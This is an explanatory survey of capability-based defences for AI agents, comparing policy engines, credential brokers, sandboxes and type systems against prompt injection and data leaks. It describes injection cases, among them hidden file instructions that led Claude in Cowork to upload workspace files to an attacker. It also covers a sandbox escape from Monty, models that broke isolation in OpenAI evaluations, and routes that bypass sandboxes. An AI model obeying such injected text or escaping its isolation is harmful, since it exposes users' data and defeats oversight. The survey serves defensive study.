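In the main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The agent finds that the list calls for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's account on Slack, a messaging service, so the model that writes the policy proposes to allow reading email and sending Slack messages. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, another update restricts messages to that name. One of the emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker, which would need a rule allowing `send_email`.

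Before any update takes effect, a *solver*, a program that settles logical questions about formulas, compares the old and new policies. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of calls that policy *P* allows. If

*A*(*P*_new) ⊆ *A*(*P*_old),

the new policy allows nothing that the old one didn't, and Progent applies it automatically. Otherwise somebody has to approve it. The set of allowed calls can therefore never grow without approval, whatever text the model has read. In Shi and colleagues' tests, only 6% of updates needed approval.

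On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection in banking, travel and office tasks, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, another benchmark, it reduced the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. But in these tests Shi and colleagues approved every policy expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The solver's guarantee gives no protection in that setting, so the low rates show how well the model wrote rules while reading hostile text. When a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded.

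*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that people make mistakes when they write such policies by hand, and that automatic updates depend on the model ignoring malicious instructions. Mellafe Zuvic makes the more basic objection that if a model writes the rules for its own calls, the text that corrupts a call can also corrupt the rule. The solver's protection against this is only as good as the judgment of the person who approves expansions. In the example, the legitimate request to post on Slack and the attacker's request to forward the inbox both arrive in emails.

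### Where an argument came from

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, take on the problem of a harmful choice among permitted ones by recording where each sensitive value came from. For every tool call, software around the agent requests a signed token from a policy engine. AgentCap issues the token only if seven conditions hold:

1. AgentCap hasn't put the agent in isolation for earlier suspicious behavior.
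2. The requested tool is in the catalog.
3. Each protected argument has support from a trusted source.
4. The policy permits the purpose that the model has declared for the call.
5. The agent's trust score is high enough.
6. The agent already holds any rights that this one depends on.
7. The new right wouldn't complete a forbidden combination.

A gateway then checks the token and forwards the call to the tool.

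The third condition is the main defense against injected payments. In the sample policy for a bank, `recipient` is a protected argument of `send_money`. The payment can go ahead if the user wrote the recipient's name in the request, but AgentCap blocks it if the name appears only in a transaction record that the agent read. The fourth condition is weaker, because a misled model can declare an approved purpose for a harmful call.

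The trust score starts at 0.8, and each refusal multiplies it by 0.7. A single refusal therefore lowers it to 0.56, which blocks all payments because the sample policy requires 0.8 for sending money. At the default rate of recovery, the agent then needs 79 normal actions to get back to 0.8. An attacker who can't steal the money could still block payments by triggering a refusal.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran 949 attacked tasks from AgentDojo. With GPT-4o, attacks succeeded 45.63% of the time without AgentCap and 5.09% with it. With GPT-5.4, the rate fell from 33.23% to zero. AgentCap also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed, by 3.1 percentage points with GPT-4o and 7.2 with GPT-5.4. They attribute the attacks that still worked on GPT-4o to harmful answers in plain text, arguments the policy didn't protect and data fields that nobody had labeled. ScopeGate's loop can also leave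 arguments unprotected.

They also ran Progent with GPT-4o, and it completed 68.04% of ordinary tasks, compared with 78.35% for AgentCap. Shi and colleagues had reported little loss from using Progent. The comparison somewhat favors AgentCap, because its designers wrote its policies by hand from the benchmark's tools and task descriptions, while a model wrote Progent's policies during each run. Each figure comes from a single run.

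### Using a key without seeing it

Agents often need passwords and access keys, and harnesses commonly put them in a file or an environment variable where the agent can read them. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) keeps these credentials in a separate program called a broker. The agent requests permission for a specific action, such as sending a POST request to `api.example.com` at the path `/v1/chat/completions`, with a body in an approved format. If the policy allows it, the broker returns a handle that works only in that session. The agent then sends the handle with its request. The broker checks the request, adds the credential, contacts the service and returns the response with any credentials removed.

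For SSH, a way to run commands on another computer, the broker also fixes the machine, the user and the start of the command, and verifies the remote machine's identity.

When a prompt tried to make the agent reveal a web service's key, two ordinary setups leaked it in every trial, while CapSeal never did because it doesn't give the agent the key. None of the three setups leaked SSH keys. Jin and colleagues also tried to get agents to use credentials for unauthorized requests, but no attempt succeeded in any setup, so the test can't show whether CapSeal's checks helped. The broker added about 0.15 milliseconds to a web request and 0.21 to an SSH command.

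CapSeal relies on the operating system to keep the agent out of the broker's memory, so an attacker with full administrative control of the machine could still read the secrets.

### Scopes in the Model Context Protocol

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional. For servers a harness reaches over the web, it follows OAuth, the standard that lets one online service use a person's account on another. Suppose the harness connects to a file server without a token. The server rejects the request and lists the *scope* it requires, `files:read`. The user approves this in a browser, and an authorization server issues a token, which the harness sends with every request. If the agent later tries to write a file, the server rejects that request and lists `files:write`. The harness then requests a token that covers both scopes, so an agent's access tends to grow during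 a job.

Servers must reject tokens issued for other servers and must not pass them on, which prevents one kind of confused deputy. But a scope such as `files:read` covers a type of operation and doesn't identify a folder or file. A server may require different scopes for different argument values, though the protocol doesn't define how. Local servers that communicate with the harness through standard input and output don't use this authorization process. They take credentials from their environment, much as Unix programs take their access from the user's account.

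*Security Like It's 1977* (2026), by the security company Semgrep, argues that OAuth can determine whether a user may use a server, but not whether an operation prompted by a particular piece of text should reach a particular resource. A harness connected to email, a database and a shell has the combined access of all three, so text in an email can lead to a shell command.

Semgrep proposes that an agent request a token for one task. To summarize the first quarter's reports, it would get a token for reading that quarter's folder and send the token's identifier with each call.

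### Macaroons and Biscuit

Such tokens need a format, and two of the candidates let whoever holds a token make a weaker version without contacting the server that issued it. Birgisson and colleagues introduced the older one in *Macaroons* (2014). It uses a *message authentication code*, or MAC, a function of a key and a message whose output nobody can compute without the key. The server has a secret key *K* and creates a token with an identifier and the signature

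*s*₀ = MAC(*K*, identifier).

To add a restriction (a *caveat*) such as "only files in the reports folder", the holder computes

*s*₁ = MAC(*s*₀, caveat)

and passes on the identifier, the caveat and *s*₁, but keeps *s*₀. The recipient can add another caveat in the same way, using *s*₁ as the key. To remove the first caveat, the recipient would need *s*₀, which can't be worked out from *s*₁. The server knows *K*, so it can recompute the whole chain and check that the request satisfies every caveat.

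A harness could receive a token for a company's whole file server and narrow it to the reports folder before starting the agent. Biscuit, a newer token format, uses public-key signatures, so a server can verify a token without holding the secret that created it. It expresses rules in Datalog, a logic language.

Both kinds of token are strings, and anyone who reads one can use it unless a caveat ties it to one user or session. It is safest to keep the token in the harness or a broker such as CapSeal's and put only a name from the agent's table in the prompt.

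### Which of these are object capabilities?

Several of these designs use the word "capability", but they don't all work like object capabilities. Miller and colleagues sort access systems by seven criteria, three of which are useful here. The first is that anyone who can name a resource also has the right to use it. The second is that a caller must select which right it is using. The third is that a party can pass on a right only to a party it already has a reference to. Object-capability systems meet all three. Keys meet only the second, because a person must choose which key to use but can name a door without having its key and can give a copy of a key to anyone. Access lists fail the first two.

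| Design | What gives the right to act | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Per-agent table | The reference that the harness holds behind a name | Object capability, held by the harness |
| CapSeal | A handle tied to one session, one secret and a narrow kind of request | Close to an object capability, with policy checks added |
| Macaroons, Biscuit | Possession of a token | Key |
| OAuth scopes in MCP | A token for one server, plus that server's own rules | Broad key |
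| AgentCap | The policy engine's decision about this agent and this call | Mostly an access list that issues tokens |
| ScopeGate, Progent | Rules about tools and argument values | Access list |

AgentCap is the clearest example of an access list that is called a capability system. Its tokens are unforgeable, but the agent doesn't need to hold a right before it makes a call. The software around the agent requests a new token for each call, and the policy engine looks up what that agent may do. Rights that one agent passes to another are closer to capabilities, because the second agent can't get more than the first one had. Semgrep's proposal is closer to a key than to an object capability, because a call contains both a path and a token, and the server has to check that they match.

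The per-agent table meets the third condition only if the harness controls how agents pass references to each other. Miller and colleagues call file descriptors almost object capabilities, because access lists control the channel through which Unix programs pass them to each other. Agents can send each other the word `report_1`, but this gives the recipient no access until the harness adds an entry to the recipient's table.

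## Running an agent where only granted resources exist

A table of references limits an agent only if all of the agent's actions go through it. A script that the model writes and runs through a shell bypasses the table. In *Sandbox security*, OpenAI warns developers that code an agent writes can use the files, credentials and network available in its environment. To limit such an agent, a developer has to put the boundary around the running code.

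Operating systems, virtual machines and language runtimes can all provide that boundary. They differ mainly in how much the code can reach before anyone has granted it anything.

### Operating-system sandboxes in coding agents

Claude Code can run the model's shell commands in a sandbox that the operating system enforces. On macOS it uses Seatbelt, which comes with the system, and on Linux it uses a program called bubblewrap. The limits apply to each command and to every process the command starts, so a script that the model wrote a moment ago faces the same limits as `cat`. Anthropic documents these defaults:

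- Commands can write to the working directory and a temporary directory.
- Commands can read almost the whole computer, including files that hold credentials.
- Commands have no direct connection to the network. A proxy outside the sandbox connects for them, and its list of approved domains starts empty.

In the office job, a command could therefore read the saved passwords but couldn't send them anywhere until somebody approved a domain. Users can change a setting to block commands from reading their home directory. An experimental setting also lets them replace an access token with a placeholder. The proxy then inserts the real token into requests to chosen hosts, much as CapSeal's broker does.

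The sandbox also stops commands from changing the shell's startup files and the settings files Claude Code loads its permissions from, even when those files are in the working directory. Otherwise a command could give itself more access for the next run.

A rule that allows access to a single path can grant far more than it seems to. Docker, a program that runs other programs in containers, accepts requests through a special file called a socket. A command with access to this file can use everything Docker can do, which Anthropic warns is effectively access to the whole machine.

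Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and covers only shell commands. The tools that read files and fetch web pages follow separate permission rules, and MCP servers on the user's machine run with the user's full access. If a component the sandbox needs is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox.

The operating system enforces the sandbox boundary, but Claude Code also has a built-in way to run commands outside it. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the model may ask to rerun it outside. Depending on the mode, the user decides, a second model decides, Claude Code always refuses, or the command runs without any check. Administrators can disable these retries and prevent Claude Code from starting without its sandbox.

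OpenAI's Codex uses the same two mechanisms on macOS and Linux, and has its own sandbox for Windows. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex's defaults block the network and limit writing to the workspace. Inside the workspace, the version history and Codex's own settings are read-only. Codex has to ask before it edits files elsewhere or runs a command that needs the network. Its web search normally uses an index of stored pages instead of live ones, which reduces the model's exposure to hostile text.

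The cloud version of Codex also removes credentials. A setup phase installs software and can use the network and any secrets the developer has supplied. Codex then deletes the secrets and, by default, disconnects the network before the agent starts. This works only if the agent doesn't need the secrets for its task.

### A virtual machine with one folder

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, withholds files more thoroughly. It runs its code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The virtual machine contains the workspace folder that the user selected and a folder of Claude settings. The user's credentials and other files stay outside it.

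Cowork can supply a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without permission to delete. For the office job, the reports folder could be read-only. Anthropic warns that a folder may contain a symbolic link, a file that redirects to another location. The software has to follow the link before checking the path it leads to, or the link can lead outside the folder.

In the first version of Cowork, the harness ran inside the virtual machine with the agent's code, so no component outside could grant an exception. But if the machine failed to start, Cowork couldn't show the user what was wrong, so Anthropic moved the harness out and left the agent's code inside. It also moved local MCP servers out, partly because some need to reach other programs on the computer.

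The files were well contained, but the network rule was too coarse. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's own servers, so their domain was on the list of approved destinations. An outside report showed that a malicious file in the workspace could carry hidden instructions and an attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the workspace to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because Anthropic's domain was on the list.

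Anthropic concluded that an approved domain works like a capability to use every function there. The repaired proxy passes requests to Anthropic's servers only if they carry the virtual machine's own session token. In effect, this limits the grant to one account at the domain instead of the whole domain.

### WebAssembly components

WebAssembly, a format for compiled programs that originated in web browsers, has no instruction for opening a file or a network connection. A WebAssembly program can calculate freely inside its own block of memory, but to reach anything outside that memory it must call a function that its host supplied. An operating-system sandbox, by contrast, removes access that programs expect to have.

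A *component* is a WebAssembly program that declares which functions it needs and which it offers. A component for the office job might declare:

```
world summariser {
  import read-report: func(name: string) -> string;
  export run: func() -> string;
}
```

The host supplies `read-report`, calls `run` and gets the summary back as text. The component can't open the password file, because it can't call any function that opens files. A reviewer can see every route out of the component in the list of imports, but still has to read the host's code for `read-report`, for the same reasons as with `makeReader`.

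A component can also receive references to resources such as an open file. The host keeps these references in a numbered table for that component, as in Dennis and Van Horn's design.

The drawback is that most existing software is written to run on an operating system. Running a Python script this way requires a Python interpreter compiled to WebAssembly. A coding agent that builds large projects also needs compilers, version control and package installers. Components are therefore better suited to short data-processing programs than to general coding work.

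### Cloudflare's bindings

Cloudflare, a company that runs customers' programs on its servers, applies a similar idea to JavaScript. Its programs, known as Workers, reach databases and other services through *bindings*, which are objects that Cloudflare places in the program's environment. A binding is in effect a capability for one particular database, so the program needs neither an address nor a password. With the Dynamic Workers feature, one Worker can start another from code that a model has just written. Simplified, the call looks like this:

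```javascript
const worker = env.LOADER.get(jobId, () => ({
  mainModule: "agent.js",
  modules: { "agent.js": codeFromModel },
  env: { REPORTS: reportReader },
  globalOutbound: null,
}));
```

The new Worker gets one binding, `REPORTS`. The last setting stops `fetch` from reaching the internet. Without it, the new Worker inherits the network access of the Worker that started it. The bindings follow Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, since a forgotten binding means no access, but the network setting doesn't follow it.

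### The Endo Familiar

According to Endo's documentation, its Pet Dæmon service lets people send, receive and use object references under readable names. Such a name can stand for a reference in a model's text, just as `report_1` does in a per-agent table. The Endo Familiar, a 2026 prototype from the Decentralized Cooperation Foundation, has an AI agent use references through such names.

The agent starts with one document that it can read and no reference to anything else. It then receives a single directory. In Miller's terms this is an introduction, and the directory arrives as an object the agent can use, so nobody has to edit a list of permitted paths. Next the agent writes code that turns the directory into a narrower, read-only view, and gets that view back as a new reference. Code for this purpose could be as short as:

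```javascript
function makeView(directory, allowedNames) {
  const names = [...allowedNames];
  return harden({
    read(name) {
      if (!names.includes(name)) throw new Error("not in this view");
      return directory.read(name);
    }
  });
}
```

The second line copies the list, so that whoever supplied it can't add names later.

Here a program without administrative rights creates a new, weaker kind of access that nobody planned for. In Claude Code or Codex, the equivalent change would go in the settings, which the sandbox must keep the agent from editing.

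The narrower view is useful when the agent passes it to a helper program or a second agent. It doesn't restrict the agent itself while the agent still holds the directory. An injected instruction might lead the model to write a faulty view or pass on the directory instead, but the recipient then gains access to at most that one directory. The prototype shows that these steps work, but not how often a model would narrow a reference when passing on the stronger one takes no effort.

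### Agent libOS

Long-running agents can also load new instructions, write their own tools, start other agents and save their state for later. Each of these steps could widen an agent's access without anyone deciding that it should. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime built on the rule that an agent may change what it can request, but this doesn't change what it is allowed to affect.

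Agent libOS runs each agent as a process with a set of "Capabilities". Each one records a resource, the permitted operations, who issued it and who holds it. It may also have an expiry date or a fixed number of uses. Before an operation runs, six conditions must all hold:

1. The process is active.
2. One of its Capabilities covers the request.
3. The request is within the limits set for the current task.
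4. A fixed policy or a person approves it.
5. The process has enough of its budget left.
6. The request goes through one of the runtime's own typed operations.

None of these can replace another. If a careless user approves a request to read the payment account, the request still fails unless the process holds a Capability for that account. An agent that writes itself a tool called `send_report` sees the tool on its menu, but can't send anything without a Capability for the destination. An agent that restores an old copy of its state doesn't regain access revoked since then. Separate conditions govern where labeled data may go.

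These Capabilities aren't quite object capabilities, because the name of a resource is separate from the right to use it. A request names the resource, and the runtime checks whether the process's set of Capabilities covers it. A rule that denies access also overrides one that allows it, as in many access lists. Like ScopeGate, Agent libOS decides on each call whether to allow it, but its Capabilities can pass from one agent to another in equal or weaker form.

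In tests of the full runtime, all 33 tasks succeeded, with no unauthorized effects and no wrongful refusals, each out of 119 cases. Zhang also ran the system 42 times with a real model. In 12 of those runs, the model worked through a set of workflows, and all 12 were safe and fully successful. The other 30 compared giving the model a short menu of tools that grows as needed with giving it the complete list. Each approach produced 13 fully correct runs out of 15.

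Zhang treats these figures as describing one model and setup. Even after twelve safe runs, the true failure rate could be as high as 22%. The tests are better evidence that the runtime applies its rules correctly than that it will withstand a determined attacker.

Agent libOS mediates only what passes through its runtime, and Zhang doesn't claim that it provides a sandbox as strong as an operating-system kernel's. A local MCP server, for example, runs as an ordinary program under the host's account. A developer who lets the agent use such programs still needs to run them in a sandbox or a virtual machine.

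### Fine limits and broad limits

| System | What the code can reach at the start | How access grows | Smallest usual grant | What must work correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's sandbox | Most files for reading, the working directory for writing, no network | Settings, approvals, or a retry outside | A path or a domain | Operating system, proxy, harness |
| Codex on a user's machine | The workspace for writing, no network | Settings or approvals | A path or a domain | Operating system, harness |
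| Claude Cowork | The selected folder and a settings folder | The user adds a folder or connector | A folder in one of three modes | Virtual machine software, proxy |
| WebAssembly component | Its own memory | The host supplies a function or reference | One function | WebAssembly engine, the host's functions |
| Cloudflare Dynamic Worker | Its bindings, and the network unless the developer blocks it | The developer adds a binding | One method | JavaScript engine, Cloudflare's isolation, code behind the bindings |
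| Endo Familiar | One readable document | Somebody passes a reference | One method | JavaScript engine, Endo, the objects passed |
| Agent libOS | Whatever its first Capabilities cover | The host grants more | One operation, for a set number of uses | Python, the runtime, operating system |

Systems that grant access in the smallest units can restrict the fewest programs. Endo can give a program a single method of a single object, but only if the program is written in Hardened JavaScript. Bubblewrap grants access more coarsely, by path and network connection, but it can restrict any program that runs on Linux, including compilers and installers that nobody will rewrite.

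Developers can nest the two kinds. A harness could run the model's short program as a component with one import, inside a process that can access only the reports folder, inside a virtual machine. A mistake in the host's `read-report` function would then expose the reports folder but not the passwords. *Sandboxing and AI*, a security engineer's blog post (akingscote, 2026), also favors nested layers, with monitoring throughout.

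### When the enforcing code has a flaw

The argument from the graph depends on the rule that no program can create a reference from nothing. Software enforces that rule, so a bug in the software can break it.

The company Pydantic wrote Monty, an interpreter for a subset of Python, to run code from AI agents. The code can act on the outside world only through requests to the harness, so Monty avoids the paths through Python's internals that defeated pysandbox. Pydantic offered $5,000 to anyone who could get a secret out of Monty, and Owen Kwan of the security company Veria Labs won the prize in less than 48 hours.

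Hewitt (2026), in *Hack Monty*, identifies the flaw as a *use after free*, a memory error in which a program keeps using memory it has released. An attacker who controls what the program stores there next may be able to take over the whole process. Rust, the language of Monty's interpreter, normally prevents such errors, but Monty's programmers had switched off some of the compiler's checks in a few places, relying on conditions they had written down. A second bug, in the code that clears away unused objects, broke those conditions.

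The attack targeted the memory where the interpreter keeps its references, and neither bug was in the rules about what agent code may request. Hewitt draws a more hopeful lesson, that Rust confines the dangerous code to small, marked sections that reviewers can examine closely. Without those sections, the second bug would probably have caused a crash instead of a break-in. Pydantic has fixed the flaw and rechecked the remaining sections.

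Hewitt also counts it in Monty's favor that more than a million requests turned up only one such flaw. That is weak evidence, because an attacker needs only one flaw, and this one took less than two days to find. Stanislav Fort of AISLE found a separate weakness in the simulated file system, though it didn't expose the secret.

A harness can limit the damage by running the interpreter in a separate process that holds no credentials. An attacker who takes over the interpreter must still get past the operating system. Compiling the interpreter to WebAssembly has a similar effect, because a memory error in the interpreter can't alter the host's memory unless the WebAssembly engine also has a flaw.

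Boundaries around whole machines also depend on other software. In July 2026, models in OpenAI's internal evaluations got past their isolation through flaws in a shared service and went on to compromise systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Any service that several sandboxes can reach is part of the trusted computing base of all of them. At Anthropic, the widely used isolation software has held up, but the proxy the company built for Cowork failed.

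### How much a proof can guarantee

If the enforcing code is small enough, developers can prove that it has no flaw of a given kind. The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel in which programs reach memory, devices and each other only through capabilities. Its developers proved that the C code does what a precise specification requires, and that the specification keeps programs within the access their capabilities give them. The proof rules out use-after-free bugs in that code.

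Verifying the 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). The proofs assume that the processor, some start-up code and some hand-written machine instructions behave as modelled. They don't rule out covert channels based on timing.

seL4 can be this small because it leaves out file systems, network software and most device drivers. A coding agent needs all of these, and the usual way to supply them is to run Linux in a virtual machine on top of the kernel. The proof then supports the wall around Linux. It says nothing about which files the agent can reach inside.

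CHERI, a processor design from the University of Cambridge and SRI International, moves some of the enforcement into hardware. On an ordinary processor, a reference to memory is a number. A CHERI reference also carries the limits of its memory region, the permitted operations and a hidden tag. Programs can narrow a reference but can't widen it. If a program overwrites a reference with ordinary data, the processor clears the tag and the reference stops working, so even C code can't make one up.

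CHERI's limits on memory regions don't always stop a program from using memory it has freed, because an old reference keeps its tag after the program releases the memory. Preventing this requires additional software that finds old references and disables them before the memory is reused. Arm has built a prototype CHERI processor called Morello, but ordinary laptops and servers don't have CHERI processors.

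Proofs have meanwhile become much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that in October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of compiled code in 123 open-source libraries, and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to the headline of Smith (2026), *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*. That averages about 1.5 million lines per library, seven times the length of the seL4 proof.

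Nobody has to read proofs of that length, because a small program called a proof checker verifies each step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this makes proofs an ideal task for language models, since the checker rejects invalid proofs and the model has to try again. The same approach could in principle cover sandboxes, proxies and interpreters like Monty, which no company would have spent 20 person-years verifying.

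The October proofs show that 239 test programs finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they hold for inputs under 64 megabytes on a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Memory safety of this kind would have stopped the attack on Monty. Showing that a sandbox never gives a program more access than its owner granted would also require stating that property precisely and proving it.

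The software that a proven program runs on can also fail. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on the blog kirancodes, describes tests of a compression program that had been proved correct in Lean, a language for writing proofs and programs. The tests revealed a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting software the program needs to run.

A proof covers only the property someone chose to prove, even if it reaches down to the hardware. Anthropic designed Cowork's proxy to connect only to approved domains. The proxy followed that rule while the files went to the attacker's account, so a proof that it did so would have succeeded without preventing the transfer.

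## Keeping permitted access from leaking data

Suppose the agent in the office job also has to send its summary to a colleague. It now needs permission to read the confidential reports and to send messages. Each permission is reasonable on its own, but together they let the agent send the reports themselves to anyone it can message.

A sandbox doesn't prevent this leak. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, point out that the agent reads the file through a permitted file operation and sends the message through a permitted network connection. The data moves from one to the other without crossing the sandbox's boundary. A check on each tool call also misses the leak, unless it takes into account what the agent has already read.

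Such a leak doesn't require an attacker. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to answer emails. One email, from Priya, contains a preview of the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but isn't authorized to see them yet. The agent may include the figures in its reply to Marco.

Object capabilities can help if a developer splits the work between programs. The graph argument implies that a program that holds the reports and has no reference leading outside can't send them anywhere. But the program that delivers the summary needs both the summary and a reference to the mail service. The graph shows which objects can exchange messages but not what the messages contain, so it looks the same whether the agent sends a short summary or a full copy of the reports.

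### Labels that follow the data

*Information-flow control* restricts where data can go after a program has read it. Software labels each piece of data, works out labels for anything the program derives from it, and checks the labels against the destination before each action.

In Microsoft's example, a confidentiality label is the set of people who may read something. If a text *z* draws on *x* and *y*, its readers are

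*R*(*z*) = *R*(*x*) ∩ *R*(*y*),

and the agent may send *z* to a group *G* only if *G* ⊆ *R*(*z*). Priya's email has the label {Alex, Priya} and Marco's has {Alex, Marco}. A reply that the agent writes after reading both has the label {Alex}, so the software won't let it go to Marco without Alex's approval. If Priya had copied Marco in on her email, the label would be {Alex, Marco} and the agent could reply on its own.

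Integrity labels address prompt injection. They mark data as trusted or untrusted according to who could have written it, and a result is trusted only if all the data used to produce it is trusted. A policy can then forbid a payment if untrusted data may have influenced the decision to make it.

Language models make this tracking crude, because nobody can tell which parts of a long prompt affected the answer. The safe rule is to give the answer the combined label of the whole prompt. After the agent reads one email from an outsider, all its later tool calls count as untrusted. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) reports how these checks affected task completion on AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark. An ordinary agent using GPT-4o completed 98.8% of banking tasks without the checks and 37.5% with them. On Slack tasks, its completion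 rate fell from 93.3% to 20.0%.

An agent can avoid most of this loss if the untrusted or secret text never enters its main model's prompt.

### TACIT

Odersky and colleagues built TACIT (Tracked Agent Capabilities In Types). The agent writes short Scala programs instead of calling tools directly, and submits them to an MCP server. The server compiles each program and runs it only if it passes the compiler's checks.

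A *type* describes a value to the compiler, for example as text or as a number. An experimental feature of Scala 3 called *capture checking* adds the capabilities that the value can use. If `f` is an open file, these two functions have different types:

```scala
(s: String) => s.length      // String -> Int
(s: String) => f.write(s)    // String ->{f} Unit
```

The first takes text, returns a number and holds no capabilities. The second can write to `f`, and its type records this. (`Unit` means that it returns nothing of interest.)

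TACIT puts secret data in a wrapper called `Classified`. Agent code can't take the data out. It can only pass the wrapper a function to run on the data inside:

```scala
trait Classified[+T]:
  def map[B](op: T -> B): Classified[B]
```

The plain arrow in `T -> B` means that `map` accepts only functions that hold no capabilities. The result comes back in a new wrapper. Odersky and colleagues give examples of code that the compiler accepts and code that it rejects:

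```scala
// accepted
val length = summary.map(_.length)

// rejected
githubKey.map { key =>
  println(s"GitHub API Key: $key")
}
```

Counting characters requires no capability, but printing requires one because whatever the program prints goes back to the agent's model. If a function passed to `map` prints, the compiler reports an error because `map` allows no capabilities there, and the program never starts.

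TACIT confines a single function the way Cassie confined Max's calculator, except that the compiler does the checking. A wrapper in Hardened JavaScript couldn't enforce this confinement because it can't detect which references a function holds.

Types also limit how long access lasts. A program requests a folder for one block of code, and the compiler rejects any code that would carry the folder, or a file from it, out of the block. To get the same effect with Redell's forwarder, a developer would have to remember to revoke access.

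### Safe mode and the trusted model

These guarantees would fail if agent code could give the compiler a false type. A *cast* makes the compiler treat a value as having another type, so a program could use one to give the function that writes to `f` the type `String -> Unit`, which `map` would accept. Reflection could open the wrapper and take the text out, much as it took the file from `ReadOnlyReport`. TACIT therefore compiles agent code in *safe mode*, which bans unchecked casts, reflection and other features that could hide a capability from the compiler. Safe mode also blocks library code unless the compiler has checked it the same way or a person has marked it as safe.

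Safe mode can't ban exceptions, because dividing by zero or running out of memory can cause one in any program. If a function fails while working on secret data, TACIT turns the failure into an ordinary value that it can keep inside the wrapper, and hides the error message from the agent. This closes the kind of route that let code escape from pysandbox, but a mistake in the function can leave the user with an empty result and no explanation.

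The agent's own model usually runs on another company's servers, and TACIT treats it as potentially hostile. It must never see the secret text, so it can't write the summary. TACIT has a second model for this, which the user trusts and can run locally. The agent calls it with a function named `chat`:

```scala
def chat(prompt: String, message: Classified[String])
    : Classified[String]
```

The trusted model, which has no tools and keeps no record of earlier requests, reads the document and returns a summary in a new wrapper. When the program prints the summary, the user's terminal shows the text, but the agent receives only `Classified(****)`. The agent can save the summary to a protected file or ask for its length, but it learns neither the text nor the length.

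### Tests of TACIT

To test the wrapper, Odersky and colleagues set up a software project with a folder of access keys, a database and classified documents. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with 10 injected texts, for 120 trials. In 11 further trials, the user asked for the secrets directly or gave a false reason for needing them, such as an emergency password change. They ran all 131 trials on two models, once with the secrets in the wrapper and once with them in plain text.

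| Share of trials with no leak | Wrapped | Plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, injected texts | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, malicious requests | 100% | 81.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, all trials | 100% | 98.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5, injected texts | 100% | 97.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5, malicious requests | 100% | 27.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5, all trials | 100% | 91.6% |

Without the wrapper, Claude leaked a secret twice and MiniMax 11 times. Both models also did somewhat better on the ordinary tasks with the wrapper. Claude completed 99.2% of them with the wrapper and 83.3% when the secrets were plain text. The gap arose partly because Claude sometimes ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an injection in the plain-text trials.

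Finding no leaks in 131 trials doesn't rule out a true leak rate of 2%. The compiler's rule is better evidence than the trials, because it applies to every program the agent might submit. The trials mainly show that the implementation has no obvious flaw.

Writing Scala did little harm to the agents' performance. On τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with TACIT than with ordinary tool calls. Odersky and colleagues attribute the gains to more structured tool results and the compiler's error messages. On SWE-bench Lite, which asks agents to fix real software bugs, MiniMax M2.5's score fell from 43.3% to 41.7% with TACIT. However, the customer-service tools returned ordinary values, so the τ²-bench scores don't measure how working with wrapped data affects performance.

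In the AgentDojo tests, TACIT wrapped emails, files, web pages and reviews that an attacker might have altered. The agent's model never read the injected text, and AgentDojo counted only one of 1,926 attacks as successful. In that trial, an attacker had planted a recommendation for another hotel in the reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews to the user, and AgentDojo counts any mention of the other hotel as a success for the attacker.

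### Where TACIT's guarantee stops

TACIT doesn't cover covert channels, such as how long a function inside the wrapper takes to run.

It also can't check other programs that the agent starts. A developer can limit which commands the agent can run, but a permitted command runs outside Scala with whatever access the operating system gives it. Odersky and colleagues therefore recommend running TACIT inside a sandbox.

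The trusted computing base includes the Scala compiler, the runtime, the trusted model and TACIT's library of about 1,000 lines. Library authors can exempt a module from the safe-mode rules if they have verified it themselves. If they miss an error, agent code can use a capability that its type doesn't record. An error in Joe-E's list of permitted Java methods has the same effect.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, attaches the protection to the data instead. It builds on Simon Willison's *dual LLM pattern*, in which a privileged model decides what to do and sees only trusted text, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL applies the pattern.

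The privileged model gets the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a complete program in a subset of Python before the agent has read anything else. For the office job it might write:

```python
reports = read_folder("reports")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarize these.", reports)
send_message("Julie", summary)
```

CaMeL's interpreter runs the program and keeps the reports and the summary in variables that the privileged model never sees. An instruction hidden in a report can't add a second message or change the recipient, because the program was complete before the report was opened.

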